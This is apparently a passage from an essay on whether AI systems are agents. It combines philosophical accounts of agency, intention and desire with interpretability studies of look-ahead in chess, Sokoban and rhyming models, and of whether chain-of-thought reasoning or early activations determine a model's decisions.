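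In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models with only pretraining are not agents. During pretraining, the next token comes from the training text whatever the model predicts, so the model cannot learn to exploit the effects of its outputs. Once in use, it receives its own outputs as inputs, but it was not trained to use this. Butlin would not call it agency if the model considered which words could come later only to predict the next word better.

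He revised this view in a later paper, *The agency in language agents*. According to a lecture on the paper, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now considers basic language models borderline agents, because they may learn systematically from the text in their prompt. He counts chat assistants trained by reinforcement learning as agents because the reward depends on the whole reply, so the model can learn to produce early tokens that make a good reply more likely. He qualifies this because the training rewards single replies, not whole conversations. His clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts at a task and uses the results in later attempts.

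### Acting for a reason

A system may pursue outcomes without having reasons in the way people do. Donald Davidson set out the standard account of acting for a reason in his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. An agent's main reason for an action is a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. For instance, a woman opens a window because she wants to cool the room and believes that opening the window will cool it.

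Davidson argued that the reason must also cause the action. Suppose the woman knows that her guest likes fresh air and wants to please him. She now has two reasons to open the window, and either would justify doing so. But she may have opened it only because she was hot. Davidson would explain this by saying that her wish to cool the room caused her to open the window and her wish to please her guest did not. Many philosophers at the time held that reasons make actions intelligible without causing them. Their view makes it hard to explain what "because" means when someone has two good reasons and acts on only one.

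However, a reason for doing something can cause the behaviour without making it intentional. In an example Davidson gave in 1973, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify how reasons must cause behaviour for it to be intentional.

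A common answer since then is that the reason must guide the behaviour as well as start it. If the climber were letting go on purpose and saw that the falling rope would drag him down too, he would tighten his grip, but if nerves were loosening his grip, he would drop the rope anyway. This answer works for the climber, though philosophers still disagree about whether it covers every deviant case.

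The same problem affects steering experiments. Adding a vector that encodes danger may make a model refuse a request, but it might do so by disrupting later processing, much as fear loosened the climber's hands. We have better evidence of guidance when the output changes to fit what the activations encode. The Othello-GPT experiment came closer to providing such evidence, because changing the encoded disc on one square led the network to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

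It is also disputed whether a machine needs anything like human beliefs to act for a reason. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement-learning systems that search forward with a model of their environment can do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". These systems represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts.

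Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control under another name. He draws on the traditional view that acting for a reason requires the reason to be the agent's own. He suggests that two abilities are together enough for this. The first is having beliefs, meaning structured states that the system can combine with one another and with different motives, and revise when it gets new evidence. The second is being able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether these abilities are necessary or something simpler would be enough.

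### Intentions that constrain later conduct

Many human choices concern things we will do later. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that the intentions behind such choices are not just strong desires. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to take the 8:05 train to Leeds on Friday. Her intention does three things that a desire to go to Leeds would not do by itself:

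- It resists reconsideration. She does not reopen the question every evening unless something relevant changes.
- It gives her further problems to solve, such as buying a ticket and setting an alarm.
- It rules out incompatible options. She can want both to be in Leeds on Friday morning and to have breakfast with a friend in London, but she cannot rationally intend both.

A chess program has nothing that plays this role. It may find a strong sequence of five moves and play the first, but after the opponent replies, it searches again. If another move now scores a hundredth of a point higher, it abandons the sequence. The commuter did intend to go to the shops, but his intention did not control which way he turned.

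*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to challenge two of Bratman's claims. One is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. The other is that it shifts a person's reasoning from what to aim for to how to achieve it. Everyday behaviour supports the challenge, since people often work out how they would get to Leeds before deciding whether to go, and drop the idea when they see the fares. But this is mainly evidence against the claim that intention always comes before planning, and not against the claim that some decisions, once made, limit what we consider later.

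Language models are difficult to classify on Bratman's account. If a model writes "I will prove this by contradiction", the sentence becomes input to every later forward pass and makes some continuations much more likely than others. A system that stores notes can also carry a plan from one session to the next. Plans can therefore have some lasting influence, but an intention in Bratman's sense should also survive irrelevant pressure. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we should not assume systems built on language models can sustain coherent goals, because they inherit the underlying models' unpredictability and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. Developers have since released much more capable models, so new tests are needed to show how well current ones keep to a plan.

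*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, Toni and Everitt, 2024) defines intention more narrowly. Its formal definitions are meant for both reinforcement-learning systems and language agents, though the paper acknowledges that attributing intent to artificial agents is contentious. The definitions concern an agent's reasons for acting, so they are closer to Davidson's topic than to Bratman's account of long-term plans.

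### Desires and dimensions of agency

Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires. His examples include the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023, 25 characters in a simulated town. For each character, software stores memories and goals as text and repeatedly asks a language model what the character should do next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such systems have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories of mind. Butlin agrees that they are agents and that they represent their goals, but he doubts that they desire anything.

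Butlin relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn about Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. Radioman sees nothing good about turning radios on and doesn't want to listen to anything. His state combines with his beliefs to produce actions, as a desire does, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that desires must do more than produce behaviour that achieves a goal, and he proposes two further conditions.

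The first condition is that the system uses its goals in practical reasoning, a process whose function is to find actions that serve them. A language model's original training gave it the function of predicting text, so someone would have to show that it had also acquired this one. The second condition is that the system acquires and changes its goals in ways that tend to make them coherent. Frustration can lead a person to give up one of two conflicting desires, and reflection can strengthen or suppress a desire. The characters in the simulated town fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals.

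Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, applies a related requirement to agency itself. He argues that the capacity to pursue and achieve goals comes in degrees and varieties, and that an account of agency should also require some unity of purpose. The weakness of Butlin's version is that many human desires, such as cravings, arise without any such process and clash with the person's other desires, so coherence may be typical of human desires without being necessary for having one.

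Dung does not look for a single threshold. He describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another:

- **Goal-directedness** is minimal if attributing goals to the system helps to predict or explain its behaviour, and high if the system has goal-directed control.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to start behaving without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, to rely on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
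- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without a person carrying out or supervising the action.
- **Planning** depends on how far ahead the system can plan, and requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- **Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons in the demanding sense that includes beliefs and reflection.

A system needs only minimal goal-directedness to count as an agent. None of the dimensions requires consciousness, which Dung considers an advantage because consciousness is so hard to investigate. On this account, every living thing, including bacteria, is an agent to some degree, but a pocket calculator is not. Dung says language models have a minimal goal, predicting text accurately, but lack autonomy because they act only when prompted, and lack efficacy because they only produce text. His judgement about efficacy covers only unaugmented models.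 A model connected to software that carries out its commands would score higher on efficacy.

### The five cases compared

The table applies each account only to the behaviour in the example, so the commuter's column concerns his wrong turn, not his general abilities. Most of the verdicts on the wasp and the commuter follow from the definitions, but Butlin and Dung do not give those verdicts themselves.

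| Account | Thermostat | Digger wasp | Commuter's wrong turn | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the sampler |
| Selection for the outcome (Dickinson's test) | No | No | No | Yes | Unsettled |
| Learned sensitivity to instrumental value (Butlin) | No | No, if the routine is innate | Yes | No, if people supplied the rules and scoring | Borderline after pretraining; yes after reinforcement learning |
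| Acting for a reason (Davidson) | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Intention that constrains later conduct (Bratman) | No | No | No, his intention failed | No | Partly, while a written plan remains in its input |
| Desire (Butlin) | No | No | He has desires, but none to go to the office | No | Probably not |
| Five dimensions (Dung) | At most a minimal goal | Minimal goals, autonomy and efficacy | Habitual control, in someone who scores high on all five | Goals and search, but little autonomy or efficacy | A minimal goal, but little autonomy or efficacy without tools |

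The accounts can't be ranked from least to most demanding, because the commuter's turn passes Butlin's test and fails Dickinson's, while the chess program passes Dickinson's and fails Butlin's. Butlin's test concerns how a system came to behave as it does, and Dickinson's concerns what controls the behaviour now. So someone who says that a language model "learned to pursue a goal" may be right about its training without having shown that it compares outcomes when it answers.

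### Are the demanding accounts too demanding?

Critics often complain that the stronger accounts over-intellectualise choice by treating the most reflective human decisions as the model for all decisions. Millière and Buckner report the same complaint about theories of reasoning, some of which require a reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject theories with this requirement because they exclude unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly object to accounts of agency that require beliefs and desires, because they think such accounts would rule out most animals.

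Human examples suggest that choosing does not require reflecting on one's reasons. A three-year-old who picks strawberry ice cream over chocolate has chosen, though she may be unable to think about her reason as a reason. The fire commanders Gary Klein studied often acted on the first workable plan without reflecting on it.

Defenders of the stronger accounts can reply that a chooser needs only to be able to reflect, not to do so every time. This reply accounts for the commanders, who could explain their orders afterwards, but not for the child. Dung gives a better reason to require more than goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain calculates how to shape her hand around it, and she can neither experience nor reconsider those calculations. If any calculation about outcomes were enough for acting on a reason, these would count as her reasons too. Some further condition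 has to connect a reason to the whole agent and not just to a process inside it.

The critics are right that choosing does not require reflection. Adams and Dickinson's rats combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food, and this changed what they did. This is a good reason to say that the rats, and not just some part of them, acted on what they had learned, even if they did not think about their reasons. Reflection matters for a further ability, considering a reason and rejecting it, which is relevant to whether we can ask someone to justify what she did.

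Researchers can often show that the value of an outcome controls an animal's behaviour, but they have little evidence that animals reflect. Language models, by contrast, readily write paragraphs that weigh reasons for and against an answer, although such a paragraph does not establish that those reasons produced the answer.

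## Whether networks look ahead and compare options internally

If a written paragraph of reasons does not establish how a model reached its answer, researchers have to look for deliberation in the activations. Deliberation within forward passes would have three parts:

- **Options:** the activations represent more than one possible output or course of action, either together or one after another.
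- **Evaluation:** for each option, the network computes something that depends on how good the option is, such as where it would lead.
- **Control:** the evaluations cause the output, so that lowering the evaluation of one option can shift the output to another.

Suppose a chess network rates one move at 7 and another at 5, and plays the move rated 7. If researchers could find those ratings in the activations, they could lower the 7 to 6 and then to 4. If the network chooses by comparing ratings, it should play the same move at 6 and switch to the other at 4. Real experiments are harder because researchers first have to find where the network encodes ratings, if it does so at all.

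A language model's token scores do not count as evaluations on their own, because a score can come straight from an association, like the one between "Curiosity killed the" and "cat". The model has to evaluate the options earlier, and that evaluation has to affect the score.

Looking ahead is also different from comparing options. A network could represent the move it will make two turns from now without considering any alternative, and someone who picks the lighter of two suitcases compares them without looking ahead. Most of the experiments on chess, puzzles and rhyme tested for look-ahead, and only some of them provide evidence about whether networks compare options.

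### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose search program explores possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. In a single forward pass, the network takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

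The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes each of the board's 64 squares much as a language model processes a token. Each square has its own activations at every layer, so researchers can ask which squares matter for a decision.

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with only one winning first move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, because a network might solve easy puzzles without looking ahead. This left about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles.

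If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two moves later. To test this, they used a method called activation patching:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. They change the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, run the network again and save its activations. They choose changes that strongly affect Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network, so simple rules of thumb are unlikely to detect the difference.
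3. They run the original puzzle once more. At one square and one layer, they replace the activations with those saved from the changed position, then let the forward pass continue.
4. They measure how far the winning move has fallen in log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p.

A large fall means that the network needed the replaced information. The square with the changed piece mattered most in the early layers, and the destination square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. Neither result is surprising, because the change enters the network at the piece's square and the network reads off its move at the destination square.

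At layer 10, one of the middle layers, replacing the activations at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those at whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the first move. A transformer's attention consists of many heads, each of which carries information between positions. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. Blocking that connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

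Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece, such as those that link each square to the squares a rook could reach from it. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The network could still represent the move but could no longer use these heads to compute its effects. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

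Finally, a probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together, these results are good evidence that the consequences of a later move influence Leela's first move.

The evidence has two main limits. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and say they did not test whether Leela compares several. Their puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. Before they filtered the puzzles, the share was 47%. The effects were weaker in the 17% of filtered puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

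### Two lines of play at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer and alternative lines of play in the same network. Probes could recover the destination of the seventh move (counting both players' moves), though only slightly better than from an untrained network. The layer-12 head helped with the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third. It mattered most when two successive moves landed on the same square and when the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves went to three different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

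To study alternatives, Cruz chose 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. He patched the destination of the third move in B's line. This often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching A's line often made it more likely to play B. So Leela represents more than one line in these positions, and later moves in each line affect its choice of first move.

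Leela's probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score for B makes A more probable, even if the two lines don't interact until the final softmax. Deliberation doesn't require them to interact earlier. For example, someone who rates two flats out of ten on separate days and then takes the higher-rated one has compared them.

It is unclear whether the information about B's third move works as a rating. It might indicate that B leads to a win, or only that the position has a pattern in which moves like B tend to be good. Cruz says he cannot tell whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The heads that follow each piece's movement are evidence for planning, because blocking them removes information about what the later move would do. The network's dependence on particular arrangements of squares suggests that it looks ahead only in kinds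 of position it has learned to recognise. It could be doing both, as Klein's fire commanders did when they recognised a type of situation and then imagined how a plan would go.

The quality of Leela's play could not have settled whether the network looks ahead and compares options internally. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes another strong chess network that plays without a search program. "Amortized" means that most of the computation for planning happens during training, so the system does not have to search at each move. The leading engines of the time, including Stockfish and the full version of Leela, combined a neural network with search.

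The DeepMind network's strong play without search doesn't establish whether it relies on pattern recognition or searches internally. "Without search" means only that no search program surrounds the network, which was also true of Leela's network in the patching experiments. Jenner and colleagues note that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the DeepMind network may look ahead too. Researchers would have to examine its activations to find out.

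Leela's network looks ahead, but not every account of agency would count it as an agent. Its developers trained this version by supervised learning to match the results of an earlier version's searches. Butlin's account would therefore treat it much like a copy of a reinforcement-learning system, and he does not count such a copy as an agent, however well it behaves.

### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

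Researchers have looked more closely at how plans form in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The best-studied Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next as a kind of working memory. It has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and was not given a program that predicts what each move will do.

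In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. These requirements are close to the definition of deliberation used here, but an agent might meet them by checking and revising a single plan.

To read out the network's plans, researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that received only the board position did much worse, so the probes reading the network were not solving the puzzle themselves.

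Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that led along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, it succeeded in 90 to 99% of cases when they tried to change the player's route and in 56 to 81% when they tried to change a box's route. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in at most 34%.

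This is strong evidence that the plans influence the moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes from the decoded arrows in selected levels. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to. These examples suggest that the network checks its plans, but they don't show how.

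### What extra computing steps changed

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave a network of the same design more time before its first move by showing it the opening position several times without carrying out the moves it produced. Six of these extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

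During the extra steps, the plans that probes decoded from the network became longer and more accurate. The improvement seems to come mainly from avoiding hasty pushes. Without six extra steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it needed those steps to solve.

The network sometimes gained computing time on its own by walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. The decoded plan was usually worse when a circle began than at comparable moments in other levels (51% against 68% on a standard measure of accuracy), but it then improved faster than usual. Giving the network six extra steps of computing time at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

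Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with the option of standing still, at a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles. The circling therefore seems to have been mostly a behaviour that training rewarded because it gave the network more time to compute, rather than a by-product of confusion.

Improving a plan is different from choosing between plans. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Search in this sense is nearly the same as deliberation. They found no representation of each plan's value and no sign that the network they studied held several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search.

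Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights directly and worked out much of the mechanism. Each square has activations that stand for directions. A high value for "right" at a square means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what the network had stored in these activations from earlier steps reduced its success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining activations.

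The network builds routes from both ends:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets as possible starts and ends of routes.
2. Its learned weights extend each piece of route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along the route, which erases the last few steps before a dead end and leaves room for another route.
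4. When two pieces of route conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

To test this account, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network, trained only on 10×10 boards, could then solve a 40×40 level.

The competition between conflicting routes is the nearest thing to a comparison of options in this work. The rival routes are the options, and the winner determines where the box goes. It is less clear whether a route's strength amounts to an evaluation of it. Obstacles weaken a route, so its strength partly reflects whether it is possible. But the weights also favour going straight over turning, which is a rule of thumb rather than an estimate of how well a route will work out.

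In the experiment by Bush and colleagues, the network normally took the shorter of two routes, possibly because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, so that route gains strength first and suppresses the other. The shorter route would then win without the network measuring the length of either. Whether this is deliberation depends on whether an evaluation has to represent how good each option is, or only has to make better options more likely to win.

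### Rhymes planned in advance

Ordinary text has no fixed list of moves or clear measure of winning. To test language models for look-ahead, researchers therefore need cases where the right word now depends on a later word. Rhyming couplets are useful because the second line has to make sense and end on a particular sound.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, completes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

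The researchers analysed the model with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce parts of the model's computation from simpler components called features. Each feature responds to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit" or the sound of a rhyme. By tracing how features strengthened one another, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", the word that introduces the comparison with a starving rabbit.

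When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. When they injected a feature for a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", the model wrote a line that ended with that word. Changing the same features at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

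The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether their transcoder had missed such features in the other poems or the model had sometimes written without planning.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. It involves no backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

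Both parts are claims about causes, which a probe alone cannot establish. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs, but the model would not need a plan to produce them.

The simplest test checks whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The test covered five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

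In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so they had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

The "accountant" features might have raised the score for "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed while strengthening the "accountant" ones. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is better evidence of a plan than a direct link between the two words would be.

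In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. When the researchers steered the models towards chosen words in ordinary prose, they found some forward and backward planning, and both increased with model size.

### Where the rhyme is stored

A paper from three months earlier, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), had found planning to be much more widespread. It tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding a vector computed from first lines with the two rhymes. They added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

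This steering changed the rhyme about as reliably as the models rhymed without it, except in the models that were weakest at rhyming. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Without steering, one model followed a line about freedom and a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

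Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second lines prepared for their rhymes. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply the missing word. If the original line had prepared for its rhyme with "trick", the model should still produce a word with that sound more often than chance. All the models did, and the researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models, starting from 1 billion weights.

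Researchers steered the model at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with, and this is the weak point in the steering evidence. If they make that word's activations resemble those of a word with a different sound, a model could improvise until the end of the second line, then attend to the altered word and rhyme with it. This would look like a changed plan. The test with the missing word is harder to explain by improvisation, but the model might still take the rhyme into account again at every word, without storing a plan at the line break.

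In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions directly in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could recover information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. To test whether the models relied on this information, they used activation patching, replacing the activations at either the last word or the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme.

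Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. Patching the last word worked up to about layer 30, after which its effect dropped sharply. Patching the line break at layer 33 made 63% of the second lines take the other couplet's rhyme. The model had apparently moved the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of error from 48 to 78%, but the same shift appeared in every pair.

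In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect, while patching the last word changed the rhyme. This included models with 32 and 70 billion weights, where the probes had found a clear signal at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that information about the rhyme may be present at the line break simply because the model attends from there to the last word, even if nothing later uses it.

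In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for rhyme plans in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found none at the line break. When he injected a feature for another word there, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. He also replaced the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement.

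Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of Anthropic's result, partly because his method was different. Anthropic's researchers found their features by tracing back from a word the model had produced. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, and these tend to make the model write the word immediately. That would explain why the injected word came first in the line. The test that replaced all the activations does not depend on finding the right features, so it is the stronger evidence that these small models keep no usable rhyme plan at the line break.

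### Scale and method

Model size explains some of the differences between these studies. The "a" and "an" tests, the probe signals at the line break and the effects of steering in prose all improved with size, and Jacopin studied some of the smallest models. But size cannot explain everything, because the Llama model with 70 billion weights did not store its rhyme at the line break, while a Gemma model less than half its size did. The models' design or training must matter too, although these experiments do not identify what makes the difference.

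Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count a representation at the end of the first line that affects both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and for most models they accept one at that line's last word. Ma and Rui look for a representation at the line break that the model uses. They interpret the steering results as showing that most open models keep the rhyme information at the last word, which agrees with their own findings. Most models may therefore prepare for a rhyme as they write, while only a few first gather the information at the line break.

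Claude 3.5 Haiku remains the best example of a language model that plans a rhyme at the line break and writes towards it. It is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic has not released its weights. Ma and Rui found independent support in Gemma-3-27B for the claim that a model can use a rhyme stored at the line break, but they measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the rest of the line led up to it.

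### Representing a word and weighing it

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two possible endings for the line, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, and changing them changed the line. This is good evidence that the model had options that influenced its output, but not that it compared them. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and "rabbit" may have been stronger because rabbits are associated with carrots. If so, removing "rabbit" would let "habit" take its place without the model comparing the two. The definitions of forward and backward planning do not require alternatives. A model that represented only "rabbit" from the start and wrote towards it would satisfy both.

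An evaluation should respond to whatever bears on how good an option is, including considerations that never appeared with that option in training. The link with carrots could be called an evaluation because it makes the more suitable word stronger, but an association also does this in familiar cases. The same issue arose with the strength of routes in Sokoban.

Cruz's experiment came closer to testing this, because when he disturbed information about where one line of play would lead, Leela became more likely to choose the other. A comparable test for language could use a prompt that allows both "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper". Researchers would first confirm that the model represents both nouns before it writes "a" or "an". They would then add an instruction that makes one noun a worse choice for an unusual reason, such as a rule against using the letter "b" in the answer.

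If the model weighs the two words, the instruction should weaken its representation of "bookkeeper" and make "an" more likely. The researchers would also need to restore that representation while leaving the instruction in the prompt. If "a" then became more likely again, this would be evidence that the model's assessment of the word had controlled its choice of article. They would have to repeat the test with many instructions to rule out a learned response to any one of them.

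## Whether written reasoning is where the decision is made

The experiments on chess, Sokoban and rhyme tested for deliberation inside forward passes. A language model may also deliberate in its chain of thought, the text it writes before an answer. Suppose a user asks whether to travel to Leeds by train or car. The model writes down the cost and duration of each trip, compares them, and recommends the train. The text contains two options and an evaluation of each, but deliberation also requires the evaluation to control the recommendation. The evaluation has no such control if the model would have recommended the train whatever it had written about the car.

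### What writing adds to a forward pass

A single forward pass through a network with 40 layers can carry out at most about 40 steps in a row, however hard the question is, because each layer builds on the results of the layers below it. Attention does not remove this limit, because at layer 10 it can use what layer 9 computed at earlier positions in the text, but not what layer 30 computed there. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a written token, which becomes input to the next pass.

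A model can work out whether a long string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s by writing down the running answer after each digit. For 1, 1, 0, 1 it would write "odd, even, even, odd". Each word depends only on the word before it and the next digit, so each pass through the network needs little computation.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number. Without a chain of thought, they can solve only problems in the class AC0, which excludes the odd-or-even problem for long strings. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can.

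The power a chain of thought adds also depends on its length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 digits) adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length (about 1,000 steps for the same input) lets a transformer keep track of a changing state.

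These theorems concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and training may not find such weights. But experimental results are consistent with them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The model solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out intermediate steps and 5.2% when it had to answer directly.

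So some answers depend on the written reasoning. On other tasks, however, researchers can predict a model's answer before it has written a word. This is a more immediate problem than the separate objection that a text built from random draws may not count as anyone's deliberation.

### Tool decisions that a probe can read in advance

Many language models can use tools, such as web search, which other software runs when the model writes a request. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked when a reasoning model decides whether to call a tool. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of prompts, When2Call and BFCL. The available tools fit the user's request in some prompts but not in others.

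Researchers trained probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random prompt that led to a call above a random prompt that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, and above 0.9 in the fourth. It fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

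To test whether this early signal influences the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues used the early activations to build a steering vector that points from not calling a tool towards calling one. They tried adding it and subtracting it, each on 100 new prompts per setting. At the greatest strength, these percentages of decisions flipped:

| Model | Prompts | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
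|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered both models with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, which was judging whether statements were true or false. This flipped no decisions, so the earlier flips were not just a result of disturbing the network.

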